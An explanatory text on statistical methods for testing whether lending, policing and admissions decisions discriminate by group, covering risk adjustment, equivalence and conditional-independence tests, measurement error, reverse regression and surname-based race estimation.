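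Officers also saw things they did not write down, such as evasive answers, that might have made someone seem more dangerous in person than on paper. The third step in the 2019 version is to assume a hidden factor that triples both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. To test whether this assumption was severe enough, the researchers deleted 20 recorded circumstances from their artificial data and found that a factor of this strength could account for more than the resulting error. When they assumed such a factor in the real data, the gaps for both groups remained.

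The later version replaces the hidden factor with one number, ε, the average difference between true and estimated risk. For a given ε, an algorithm searches for the true risks that would make the gap as large or as small as possible, while keeping the average risk of frisked people in each group at its observed value. In the example included with the researchers' software, *rar*, a gap of 10 points could disappear if the estimates were wrong by about 4 points on average.

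For New York, the researchers set ε at 0.7 percentage points, which is large compared with the average risk of 1.7%. In their simulations, that value corresponded to severe gaps in the records. The citywide result was fairly robust to errors of this size, but results for parts of the city were less so. In the neighbourhoods where the smallest share of stops involved white people, such errors could have reversed the gap or hidden one about ten times larger.

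Choosing different controls cannot correct for people missing from the records. In 2013, a federal court ruled that the New York Police Department's stops violated the Constitution and ordered reforms. According to the NYPD Monitor's *13th Report and Submission Letter* (2023), frisk rates after the order no longer differed significantly by race. But when the analysis allowed for stops that officers had not documented, the frisk rate between 2016 and 2019 appeared to be 8 to 14 percentage points higher for Black people than for white and other people.

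### Other things to hold fixed

A disparate-impact case usually has three stages. The plaintiff shows that a policy falls harder on one group, the defendant tries to justify it, and the plaintiff can still win by proposing an alternative that works as well and does less harm. Raw approval rates bear on the first stage. Grossman and colleagues place risk-adjusted gaps mainly at the second, because these gaps show how much of the difference in approval rates risk can explain.

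In the third stage, Grossman and colleagues compare the actual gap with the gap under an efficient policy. Suppose police searched 10% of white drivers and 25% of Black drivers, but would have found just as much contraband by searching everyone with more than a 10% chance of carrying it. If that rule meant searching 15% of white drivers and 20% of Black drivers, much of the original gap was avoidable. In data on about 1.5 million California stops from 2022, they found rules that would have recovered more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial gaps.

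An officer making a split-second decision can't consult a complex model, so a fair comparison may have to use a simpler rule. This reason is weaker for lenders, because many already use complex models. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Kim and Eisler (2026) argue on similar grounds that disparate-impact law works better for algorithms than for human decision-makers, since a plaintiff can test an algorithm's justification and propose alternatives.

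The economists Arnold, Dobbie and Hull hold fixed what people would actually have done, rather than their estimated risk. For bail decisions, they compare how often judges release Black and white defendants who would have complied with the terms of release, do the same for defendants who would not have, and combine the two gaps. Grossman and colleagues reject this as a measure of disparate impact, because it can show a gap even when a judge applies the same standard to everyone. In their example, two groups each have 100 defendants. High-risk defendants, 30 in the first group and 40 in the second, have a 40% chance of violating the terms, and the rest have a 10% chance. The judge detains every high-risk defendant and releases everyone else. Of the defendants who would have complied, the judge releases 78% in the first group and 69% in the second. This difference comes entirely from the groups'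 different mixes of risk, a problem called infra-marginality. To close the gap, the judge would have to detain some low-risk people or release some high-risk ones.

In 2021, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues proposed the *input accountability test* for examining inputs before they are used to make decisions. The decision-maker first names a legitimate target, such as creditworthiness. The checker then predicts each input from the target and tests whether the part of the input that the target does not explain is correlated with the protected attribute. Suppose an employer needs strong workers and selects by height. Among equally strong applicants, men are on average taller than women, so height fails the test and the employer should measure strength directly.

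The loyalty card also fails this test, because it is strongly related to sex and unrelated to repayment. The test is stricter than risk adjustment on mixed features, which predict repayment but also reveal A beyond what repayment explains. Such a feature fails the test outright, whereas under risk-adjusted regression the lender could still use it to the extent that it predicts repayment.

The input test also depends heavily on how well the checker can measure the target. In the lending example, income passes if the target is each applicant's true chance of repaying, because it matches that chance exactly. If the checker knows only whether each person repaid, income fails badly. At the repayment rates above, if everyone got a loan, 84% of the women who repaid would have high incomes, against 24% of the men who repaid. With true qualification Q as the target, the lender's credit score passes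 only if the measurement bias δ is zero, which the checker can't test directly because nobody observes Q.

### When people disagree about the objective

Risk-adjusted regression also needs a target, and critics can object that the chosen risk is not all that matters. Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues, in *Empirical Approaches to Identify Systemic Discrimination in Policing*, give the example of public transport, where a weapon may do more harm and officers might reasonably frisk people at a lower risk. If minority groups use public transport more, the method will report a gap that has a good explanation. A lender could similarly say that it cares about profit, which depends on loan size and interest rate as well as repayment.

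Jung and colleagues accept that the method suits decisions with a clear and measurable objective. For other cases, they suggest adding specific controls and stating a reason for each. In New York, they controlled for location using the police precinct and the type of place, such as public housing or public transport, and gaps remained for both groups. They argue that legitimate reasons other than risk are usually few enough to list, unlike the many small clues that might affect risk.

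Each extra control can bring back included-variable bias. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a hypothetical police force that frisks everyone entering or leaving public housing, although the residents are no more likely than others to carry weapons. If most of the residents are Black or Hispanic, the policy burdens them for no reason, and a checker who controls for public housing will miss that burden. Location therefore belongs among the controls only if the police can show that frisks at public housing achieve more than frisks elsewhere.

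People can agree on the objective and still measure it badly. If the lender wrongly records some group 0 borrowers as having defaulted, the checker will underestimate the group's chance of repaying, and the lender's refusals will look better justified than they are. The check with ε doesn't cover this error, because it relies on the recorded outcomes of approved people in each group being correct.

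## Testing for a remaining group difference

After choosing the controls, the checker tests whether any remaining gap between groups is real or due to chance. A lender's records are only a sample of the decisions its policy would produce, so some gap will nearly always appear by chance. In a small sample, even a large gap that is real can be hard to distinguish from chance.

### Counting approvals within each income level

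When the controls have only a few values, the checker can compare the groups at each value and add up the results. The standard method is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which statisticians developed in the 1950s.

The original lender favoured men by 15 points at each income level. Men made up 80% of the low-income applicants, so if sex made no difference, they would have received about 33.6 of the 42 loans in that group. They received 36, an excess of 2.4. High-income men would have received 11.6 of the 58 loans but received 14, also an excess of 2.4. The total excess is 4.8.

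The test compares this total with how much it would vary by chance. The variance at each income level is

V = (men × women × approvals × refusals) / (N² × (N − 1))

where N is the number of applicants at that level. This is about 3.94 at each level and 7.87 overall, so the test statistic is 4.8² / 7.87, or about 2.9. If approvals ignored sex at each income, a value this large would turn up about 9% of the time (p ≈ 0.09). By the usual 5% convention, the lender passes.

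If the lender had 2,000 applicants and the same approval rates, the statistic would be about 29.5. Chance would produce a value at least that large less than once in ten million samples, so the lender would fail the test even though its policy hadn't changed. With 200 applicants, the test would detect a real gap of 15 points only about 40% of the time, so finding "no statistically significant difference" is very weak evidence that the decisions are independent of sex.

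### Making the lender show that the gap is small

A significance test assumes there is no gap unless the data show one. Huang and Hooker point out that this works poorly for small datasets, where real gaps go undetected, and for large ones, where even trivial gaps are significant. They recommend equivalence testing, which reverses the assumption. The checker first chooses a margin, the largest tolerable gap, and assumes that the real gap is at least that large. The lender passes only if the test rejects this assumption. At the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie inside the margin.

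Here are the results for the original lender at two sample sizes, and for a much larger lender with a gap of one point, using a margin of 5 points:

| Applicants | Observed gap | 90% interval | Significance test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15 points | 1 to 29 | Pass | Fail |
| 2,000 | 15 points | 11 to 19 | Fail | Fail |
| 200,000 | 1 point | 0.5 to 1.5 | Fail | Pass |

(The significance test in the first row corresponds to a 95% interval, which runs from about −1 to 31 and so includes zero.)

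Failing an equivalence test does not prove a violation. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) treats proof of a violation as a separate question of whether the gap exceeds the tolerance in a harmful direction specified in advance. With 2,000 applicants, the whole interval is above the 5-point tolerance, so a regulator could establish a violation. With 200, the interval spans the tolerance, so neither the lender nor the regulator can prove its case.

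This approach makes it hard for small lenders to pass. A lender with 200 applicants, split between incomes and sexes as above, could not pass with a 5-point margin even if its policy had no gap, because the interval would be too wide. With 2,000 applicants it would pass about 13% of the time, and with 10,000 about 98% of the time. The checker could use a wider margin for small lenders, which would allow larger gaps, or pool several years of decisions, which may hide a recent change in policy.

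### Gaps that cancel

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test adds up one group's excess approvals across strata, so excesses with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose a lender has 500 men and 500 women at each of two income levels. It approves 55% of men and 40% of women at the low level, and 40% of men and 55% of women at the high level. The gaps are +15 and −15 points, so the statistic is zero, and it would still be zero with a million applicants in the same proportions. With enough applicants, an equivalence test on the average gap would also pass this lender.

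A checker can keep opposite gaps from cancelling by testing each income level separately and adding the test statistics, which are squares and so can't be negative. Here they add up to about 45, which is overwhelming evidence of dependence. With many strata, though, this test has less power to detect a small gap that is the same in all of them. Whichever test the checker uses, the report should give the gap and its interval for each stratum.

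*On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) defines ε-conditional parity to hold when, at every value of the controls, the distributions of decisions for any two groups are within a distance ε of each other. Here ε is an equivalence margin that applies to every stratum rather than to the average.

### When almost nobody shares the same score

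Stratified tables stop working when the controls are finely graded, because hardly any two applicants match. The checker can group credit scores into bands, but scores still vary within each band. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 in each group, group 1 averages 0.5 higher, and each extra point raises anyone's chance of approval by 20 percentage points. If the bands are one point wide, members of group 1 still score about 0.04 points higher on average than members of group 0 in the same band. A lender that considers only the score will therefore show a false gap of about 0.8 percentage points. That gap is within any sensible margin, but it would almost certainly be statistically significant in a test on 300,000 applications. Halving the width of the bands cuts the false gap to about a quarter, but leaves fewer people to compare in each band.

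The usual alternative is a regression, which fits a formula such as

log-odds of approval = a + b·X + c·A

and tests whether c is zero. This uses all the data at once, but it assumes that X affects the log-odds in a straight line and that the gap between groups, in log-odds, is the same at every X. If the second assumption is wrong, gaps can cancel as before. If the first is wrong, the regression can find a gap that doesn't exist.

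Suppose a lender offers everyone $1,000 at income level 1, $4,000 at level 2 and $9,000 at level 3. Everyone in group 0 is at level 2. In group 1, half are at level 2 and a quarter are at each of the other levels. A straight-line regression of loan size on income and A estimates a $500 advantage for group 1 at the same income, even though loan size depends only on income. The error arises because loan size rises with income along a curve, which a straight line can't fit. More data would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

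*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proposes the generalised covariance measure, a test that lets the checker use any prediction method, including flexible machine-learning models. The test has four steps.

1. Predict the decision from the permitted features, and call the prediction d̂(X).
2. Predict group membership from the same features, and call the prediction â(X).
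3. For each applicant, multiply what the two predictions missed: R = (D − d̂(X)) · (A − â(X)).
4. Test whether the average of R is zero, using T = √n · mean(R) / sd(R). If D is independent of A given X and the predictions are good, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution.

In the loan table, approval and being a man are coded as 1, and refusal and being a woman as 0. For applicants with low incomes, the predictions are 0.42 for approval and 0.8 for being a man. An approved man therefore contributes (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.116, and an approved woman contributes (1 − 0.42) × (0 − 0.8) = −0.464. The average over all 200 applicants is 0.024, which is the 15-point gap multiplied by the shares of men and women at each income level (0.15 × 0.8 × 0.2). T is about 1.8, close to the square root of the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic (1.7). Because the gap is multiplied by both shares,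 a stratum has more weight when the groups are evenly mixed in it and no weight when it contains only one group.

The test's main advantage is that its bias is a product of two prediction errors, so an excellent prediction can compensate for a mediocre one. The product of the two mean squared errors has to shrink faster than 1/n, which holds if each shrinks faster than 1/√n. The test's weakness is that it measures only an average. If two equally mixed strata of the same size have gaps of +15 and −15 points, the average is zero, and Shah and Peters acknowledge that their test can have no power in such cases.

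Kernel tests can find these gaps by using a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two people are. Like the generalised covariance measure, a kernel test first removes whatever X predicts about A and D. It then multiplies three similarities for every pair of applicants: how similar they are in their features, in what remains of A, and in what remains of D. Pairs with very different features get little weight, so a gap favouring men on low incomes does little to cancel one favouring women on high incomes. Kernel tests can also detect differences other than in averages, such as loan sizes that vary more in one group.

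*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the generalised covariance measure is nearly a special case of the best-known kernel test, one that treats all pairs of cases as equally similar in the control X. In the paper's simulation, the dependence changes sign smoothly as X increases and averages out to zero, so the covariance measure cannot detect it. A kernel test can, but only if the range of X values it treats as similar is about right. If the range is too wide, the test averages positive and negative dependence together, and if it is too narrow, each neighbourhood has too little data.

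### Why no test works for every lender

All these methods for finely graded controls have to assume something about how decisions and group membership vary with X. Shah and Peters proved that this is unavoidable. Suppose the controls are continuous, and a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which D is independent of A given X. Then for any distribution in which D depends on A given X, the test detects the dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than failing 5% of lenders at random.

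The proof works by hiding the applicant's group in the far decimal places of X. For any lender that treats the groups differently at the same score, we can construct a second lender whose scores are almost identical but contain a code for the applicant's group around the thirtieth decimal place. Anyone who knows the second lender's exact score for an applicant also knows the group, so A adds nothing once X is fixed and conditional independence holds. No realistic sample can distinguish the two lenders. Since the test has to pass the second lender at least 95% of the time, it will also pass the first at least 95% of the time.

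The problem arises when the controls are continuous, even if decisions and groups have only two values each. If the controls have a limited number of values, the checker can avoid it by testing each stratum separately. A credit score in whole points technically meets this condition, but when the checker combines it with income, debts and employment history, most combinations will contain only one applicant, so the checker still has to compare applicants with similar values.

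The theorem concerns tests that guarantee a low rate of false alarms for all distributions at once. Most tests used in practice guarantee only that, for any given distribution, the rate settles at 5% as the sample grows. The ordinary t-test for whether an average is zero has only this weaker guarantee, and people use it without much trouble. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that conditional independence is harder to test. Even with the weaker guarantee, every test has some dependent distributions that it detects barely more than 5% of the time, however much data it gets. Earlier papers had claimed tests without this flaw, but their proofs were wrong. An author of the original kernel test agreed that its proof sketch had a gap.

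Sutherland also shows that a test with a weaker guarantee exists. Given enough data, it detects any dependence above a size the checker chooses, and it has a better than 5% chance of detecting any smaller dependence. A checker can also get around the impossibility result by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of approval and of belonging to each group, or by knowing exactly how likely someone with given features is to belong to each group. The first assumption seems reasonable for lending, since few lenders' policies depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a feature. But lenders do use cutoffs, and a method that assumes smooth changes can give wrong results near them.

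### False alarms from imperfect predictions

He et al. argue that these tests often fail in practice because of errors in predicting D and A from X, not because of contrived distributions. Suppose that both predictions are too low by 5 percentage points for some applicants. The average of R for these applicants then shifts by 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, even if the lender is even-handed. If the predictions were off by this much for every applicant and R varied as much as in the loan table, the shift would be about 0.6 standard errors with 2,000 applicants, which is easy to overlook. With 200,000 applicants it would be about 6 standard errors, and even an even-handed lender would fail the test. The predictions therefore have to become more accurate as the sample grows.

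In simulations of the kernel test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, He and colleagues measured a rate of 21% when the dependence they were looking for involved the same features that drove the predictions. The rate was 10% when it involved different features, but the test then missed 8% of real dependences. Tuning the kernel for sensitivity can worsen the problem, because the most sensitive kernel may also be the best at picking up prediction errors. False alarms rose sharply for some kernels when the predictions were trained on 200 records, but stayed under control with 1,000. Using separate data for training and testing did not solve the problem by itself.

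A failed test on finely graded controls is therefore weaker evidence than its p-value suggests, especially when the sample is large and the gap is small. A useful check is to generate artificial decisions that depend only on X, run the whole procedure on them many times, and count the false alarms.

### A test for rankings

Some systems rank people, such as job candidates, instead of approving or refusing them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes Condor, a test for these systems that Ferrara developed with Abrate, Vitale and Bonchi. The test requires each person's features, group and rank, but no access to the system.

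Condor uses kernels to remove what the permitted features explain about the ranking and about group membership, then measures how closely the remainders are related with a score from 0 to 1. To judge whether the score is higher than chance would produce, it fits a model of group membership given the features, draws 1,000 artificial sets of group labels from it, and recomputes the score for each set. The p-value is the share of artificial scores that are at least as high as the real one. It is guaranteed to be exact only if the model of group membership is correct.

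Ferrara first tested Condor on synthetic rankings of 1,000 people that gave varying weight to protected attributes. Condor reported no dependence when the weight was zero and detected it when the weight was positive, although some results were borderline. The standard kernel test falsely reported dependence in two of the zero-weight settings, and partial distance correlation did so in nearly all of them.

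The next tests used the features of real people from two standard datasets: COMPAS, with 6,172 criminal defendants, and Adult, with 48,842 people from American census records. The rankings were again artificial, combining a score based on permitted features with one based on protected attributes. Condor and the two rival methods all found stronger evidence of dependence as the weight on protected attributes increased. When the researchers replaced the protected attributes with random noise, the two rival methods gave false alarms but Condor did not.

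The COMPAS results also show how much Condor can miss. When protected attributes had less than half the weight, the methods detected no influence from them. Ferrara counts this as correct, but a ranking that gives these attributes any weight does depend on them. If the score based on protected attributes varies less than the other score, as it may, a weight of 0.4 would change few people's ranks. Even so, concluding that the attributes have no influence is the same mistake as treating a non-significant result as independence. Ferrara also warns that Condor's scores are not comparable between datasets, which makes it hard to set an equivalence margin.

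Ferrara pairs Condor with a test of whether the ranking is associated with the protected attribute overall. Ferrara diagnoses direct influence if both tests find a link, and influence through the permitted features if only the overall test does. The reverse pattern, a link at fixed features but none overall, appears in the original loan table, where men were ahead at each income but not overall. Ferrara argues that this pattern is causally impossible, but the proof leaves out the possibility that two causal routes cancel each other out.

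When the ranking was the income recorded in the Adult data, the diagnosis for race was direct influence. This shows that race and income are associated beyond what the recorded features explain, but omitted-variable bias can produce the same result even if nobody used race in a decision.

### Berkeley's admissions

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study. The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues examined the decisions department by department and found that the gap largely disappeared, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. After adjusting for department, they found a "small but statistically significant bias in favor of women", as Ritov and colleagues recount.

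The statistical software R includes the figures for the six largest departments:

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |

Across these six departments, 45% of men and 30% of women were admitted. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel statistic, holding department fixed, is about 1.5 (p ≈ 0.22), so the test does not detect an average gap. But in department A, women's admission rate was 20 percentage points higher than men's, which gives a statistic of about 17 for that department. The six departments' separate statistics add up to about 19.9 (p ≈ 0.003). Admission within departments was therefore not independent of sex, and nearly all of the evidence comes from department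 A.

Equal admission rates for men and women in every department would not have ruled out discrimination. The statistician William Kruskal pointed out to Bickel that something unrecorded may have affected both where people applied and whether they got in. Suppose that only strong women apply to a certain department, while half of the men who apply are strong and half are weak. The department admits 80% of the strong men, 20% of the weak men and 50% of the strong women. Men and women then have the same admission rate of 50%, although a strong woman's chance of admission is 30 percentage points lower than a strong man's.

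*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) works out which causal claims such data can test. It first assumes that there are no hidden factors of this kind. Under that assumption, if sex had no direct effect on admission, admission would be independent of sex within each department. The claim of no direct effect is therefore false if the data show otherwise, but it may also be false when the data are consistent with independence. For example, a department could toss a coin for each applicant and admit women on heads and men on tails. Admission rates would be equal, but each applicant's sex would affect the result.

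If hidden factors may affect both the choice of department and admission, independence within departments is no longer the right test. Bhadane and colleagues prove that the data can then refute the claim of no direct effect only by breaking a set of inequalities. For each department,

P(applies there and gets in | man) + P(applies there and is refused | woman) ≤ 1

and the same must hold with the sexes swapped. In a million simulated draws of the probabilities that might lie behind the six departments' data, they found no violations. They conclude that whether the admissions were fair is "undecidable" from these data.

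The inequalities would have held for these applications no matter whom the departments admitted. The sum for a department can never exceed the share of all men who applied there plus the share of all women who did, and the highest such total is 44%, for department C. Even if all six departments had admitted every man and refused every woman, the data would have satisfied the inequalities. The researchers also give a formula for how large the direct effect could be. By that formula, being a woman could have changed an applicant's chances in department A by anything from −84 to +80 percentage points.

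## What measurement error does to the test

Tests of conditional independence assume the records are accurate, so errors in the credit score or the group label can create a gap between groups when the lender treats everyone alike, or hide one when it doesn't.

### How a noisy score creates a gap

Suppose the lender judges applicants on their true qualification, Q, while the checker has only the recorded score, S. This could happen if the lender also reads years of bank statements, which show almost exactly how reliable each applicant is. To keep the algebra simple, let the decision D be the size of the loan, in units of $10,000. Three equations describe the situation:

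Q = μ·A + u

S = Q + δ·A + e

D = α·A + β·Q + v

Here u is how far a person's qualification lies from the group 0 average, or from the group 1 average for members of group 1. The noise in the score is e, and v is chance variation in the size of the loan. These three are unrelated to one another and to the person's group. (Any base amount that everyone receives cancels out when comparing groups.)

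The checker fits D = b·S + a·A and interprets the coefficient a as the extra money that members of group 1 get at the same score. We can derive its value in four steps.

1. Within a group, scores and loans move together only because both depend on u. The weight on the score is therefore b = β·Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(e)), which is βr. Noise makes the lender seem to care less about qualification than it does.
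2. On average, group 1 gets α + βμ more than group 0.
3. Group 1 also scores μ + δ higher on average, and the fit attributes b times this difference, or βr(μ + δ), to the scores.
4. Whatever remains is the group coefficient:

a = α + βμ − βr(μ + δ) = α + β[(1 − r)μ − rδ]

In *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination*, Goldberger (1984) derived a = α + β(1 − r)μ for a score without measurement bias. If the score is biased in favour of group 1, this adds the term −βrδ.

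The expression in square brackets is the average difference in true qualification between members of the two groups who have the same recorded score. Suppose δ is zero, groups 0 and 1 have averages of 0 and 0.5, and an applicant from each group scores 1. A high score is partly luck, so the best guess of someone's qualification lies between their score and their group's average. With r = 0.8, the best guess is 0.8 for the applicant from group 0 and 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 for the one from group 1. A lender who can see Q will, on average, lend more to the applicant from group 1. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses the same calculation for evaluators whose scores are both noisy and biased towards one group.

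The regression correctly finds that loans differ between groups at the same score, as would any other accurate test that holds S fixed. The formula also covers approvals if the chance of approval rises linearly with Q.

### Wrong verdicts in both directions

Set β = 1, μ = 0.5 and r = 0.8. Four lenders who all judge applicants on Q give these results:

| Direct effect (α) | Measurement bias (δ) | Checker's estimate (a) | Apparent result |
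|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Favours group 1 by $1,000 |
| 0 | 0.25 | −0.1 | Favours group 0 by $1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | Favours group 1 by $2,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 | No gap |

The lender in the top row ignores group membership but appears to discriminate. The lender in the bottom row gives people an extra $1,000 for belonging to group 1 but appears not to discriminate. The noise in the score pushes the estimate up by 0.1, while the bias pushes it down by 0.2, which cancels both the effect of the noise and the real discrimination.

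Now suppose the lender's model bases its decisions on the score itself, so D = β·S. The score is the model's only input, so a is zero when the checker holds the score fixed. But a member of group 1 scores δ higher than an equally qualified member of group 0, and so gets βδ more, which is $2,500 when δ = 0.25. Using the same biased scores, the checker would pass this lender and fail the even-handed lender in the second row.

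Most lenders would use the score along with other evidence of Q. Adding a term γ·S to the lender's decision raises the real gap between equally qualified people by γδ, but the checker's estimate of the gap does not change, because the checker's weight on S rises by exactly γ.

### More data and more scores

Collecting more applications makes the checker more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose the groups are the same size, scores have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and loans follow Q exactly. A significance test would then flag the even-handed lender in the top row about 40% of the time with 200 applicants and almost every time with 2,000.

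Psychologists have the same problem when they claim that one trait predicts something over and above another. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that false-positive rates can approach 100% when samples are large and measures are moderately reliable. A later paper, *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, rejects the suggestion that a less reliable control can sometimes do less harm. This agrees with the formula above, in which the false gap from noise falls steadily as r rises. Flexible models have the problem too. In simulations with neural networks, *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that a noisy control removed only part of the bias, and that the rest did not shrink as the sample grew.

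A second score helps if its errors are independent of the first's. Averaging two scores that each have a reliability of 0.8 raises the reliability to about 0.89, which cuts the false gap from $1,000 to about $560. But if a bank sends the same wrong report to two credit bureaus, the errors in their scores aren't independent.

A checker who knows r can also correct for noise directly. Dividing b by r gives β, and the corrected estimate is the average gap in loans minus β times the average gap in scores. For the lender in the top row, this gives 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0, the true value. For the lender in the bottom row, it gives 0.6 − 1 × 0.75 = −0.15, which is further from the true value of 0.1 than the uncorrected estimate of 0. The checker can estimate r from repeated scores, but not δ, because every score may favour the same group. Estimating δ requires checking whether the score means the same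 thing in each group.

### Turning the regression around

Around 1980, several statisticians and economists proposed *reverse regression* as a different way to deal with noisy measures of qualifications in pay-discrimination cases. It tests whether men are less qualified than equally paid women, whereas the usual *direct regression* tests whether men earn more than equally qualified women.

The answers to the two questions often conflict, though one might expect both to be yes if men are overpaid. In American census figures for 1959, white men who had completed at least four years of college had a median income of $7,779, against $4,840 for non-white men with as much schooling. Yet among men who earned $3,000 to $4,000, the white men had *more* schooling, with a median of 9.5 years against 8.7. The direct comparison suggests discrimination against non-white men, but the reverse comparison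 suggests it against white men. The two comparisons also conflicted for professors at the University of Illinois, where men earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications but had published more than women on the same salary.

In the best-known case, from 1983, Conway and Roberts compared the salaries of 274 employees of a Chicago bank using six measures of education, experience and age. In the direct regression, the coefficient for being male was 0.148 on a logarithmic scale (standard error 0.036), or about 16% more pay. In the reverse regression, men were only very slightly less qualified than women on the same salary. That difference was equivalent to about 3% of pay and was not statistically significant.

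Conway and Roberts argued that the statistician has a very incomplete list of the qualifications that matter, while the bank knew more about its staff. If men are also better qualified on average in ways the list misses, omitted-variable bias will inflate the direct coefficient. This argument suited employers facing lawsuits, and Goldberger notes that some had already used reverse regression in court.

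The equations for the lender show when the argument works. The checker now fits S = c·D + d·A and converts the result into loan size as a* = −d/c. When δ is zero,

a* = α − βμ(1 − π)/π

where π is the share of the within-group variance in loans that comes from qualification. If loans follow qualification exactly, π is 1 and a* equals α, so reverse regression gives the right answer and direct regression does not. If loans also vary by chance, a* is too low. With π = 0.8, the even-handed lender in the top row of the table gets a direct estimate of 0.1 and a reverse estimate of −0.125. The truth lies between them, and some researchers proposed reporting the two as upper and lower bounds.

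Measurement bias invalidates these bounds. For the lender in the bottom row, with π = 1, the direct estimate is 0 and the reverse estimate is −0.15, so the real direct effect of 0.1 lies outside the range.

### Do the features measure qualification or cause it?

Goldberger's main objection was that incomplete records don't have to behave like noisy measurements. A year of schooling might *make* someone more productive instead of being an imperfect reading of how productive they are. In this causal model,

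Q = θ·X + w

where X is schooling, θ is how much each year adds, and w is everything else the employer knows about the person. Suppose that w is the same on average for men and women. Substituting this into the equation for D gives

D = α·A + βθ·X + (βw + v)

The part in brackets has no connection with sex or schooling, so a direct regression on X and A recovers α exactly, even though schooling is a very incomplete guide to productivity. The reverse estimate is now too low, even if pay follows productivity exactly. For example, if α is 0.1, men average 0.5 more on X, βθ = 1, and schooling accounts for 80% of the variance in pay within each sex, the reverse estimate is −0.025, so an employer who overpays men would appear to overpay women slightly.

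For a man and a woman with the same recorded X, the measurement model assumes that the man is still more productive on average, because his score is more likely to be an underestimate, while the causal model assumes that they are equally productive on average. Which model is right depends on the feature. The measurement model fits a credit score, which is a measurement. The causal model is more plausible for an applicant's existing debts, which directly affect whether they can repay. But it also requires that whatever else the lender knows, such as whether relatives could help, averages out the same in both groups, which is a strong assumption when one group is much wealthier.

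Real files contain both kinds of feature, often with errors in each. When several features each measure a different qualification with error, Goldberger could not determine in general the direction of either regression's error. In one numerical example, the direct estimate and the combined reverse estimate both exceeded the true value, so they did not bracket it.

The model that favours reverse regression can be tested. If all of the features are noisy measurements of one underlying quality, a separate reverse regression for each feature should give the same answer, apart from sampling error. Goldberger tried this on a national sample of 4,542 people, which Kamalich and Polachek had used in 1982 to argue that there was no clear-cut discrimination in the American economy. Men's estimated advantage, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.50 using education, −0.26 using time in the job and −0.95 using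 experience. The test statistic was 172, while sampling error alone would typically give about 2. Goldberger called these reverse regressions "useless as assessments of salary discrimination".

The Chicago bank passed the test. Its six separate estimates ranged from about −1.07 to 1.54, but the bank had so few employees that chance could explain a range that wide. The data are compatible with the model in which men were overpaid by 2% or 3%, and with many others. Williams (2015), in *Discrimination*, a set of lecture notes on this debate, concludes that neither regression can be called more correct until we know how the data arose.

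### Guessing the group from a name and an address

So far the checker has known everyone's group. American lenders generally may not collect applicants' race except for mortgages, so checkers often estimate it with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG). The method combines two sets of census figures:

P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) · P(area | group) / Σ P(g | surname) · P(area | g)

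The sum runs over all groups g. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group 0 and 40% belong to group 1. The applicant lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 10,000 members of group 0 and 1 in every 10,000 members of group 1. The probability that the applicant belongs to group 0 is then 0.6 × 3 / (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1), or about 82%.

The formula assumes that, within a group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Broad categories make this less plausible. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that the census puts people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent into one Asian group, although they have different surnames and live in different places. Even so, the probabilities are usually about right, in that roughly 82% of people given an 82% probability of belonging to a group do belong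 to it.

The CFPB used BISG in an analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans, according to *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019). Critics in Congress called the method junk science.

The simplest way to use the probabilities is to put each person in their most likely group. Suppose a lender approves 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. Of the people whom the checker labels group 1, 10% really belong to group 0. Of those labelled group 0, 80% do. The approval rates in the labelled groups are

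0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%

and a 20-point gap has become 14 points. In general, the true gap shrinks by the difference between the two shares, here 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. This calculation assumes that the people with wrong labels have the same approval rate as the rest of their true group.

Even an accurate labelling method can shrink the measured gap between groups when one group is small. If group 0 makes up 5% of applicants and the method labels 95% of each group correctly, only half of the people labelled group 0 belong to it, so a true gap of 20 points would be measured as about 10 points.

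### When wrong labels make a gap larger

Labelling errors can also exaggerate a gap, because they depend on where people live. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in the north of a town and 40% in the south, regardless of group. The groups are the same size, and 70% of group 1 live in the north, compared with 30% of group 0. The true approval rates are 54% and 46%, a gap of 8 points. A checker who guesses group from address alone labels everyone in the north as group 1 and everyone in the south as group 0, and finds a gap of 20 points, whereas the shrinkage formula would have predicted about 3.

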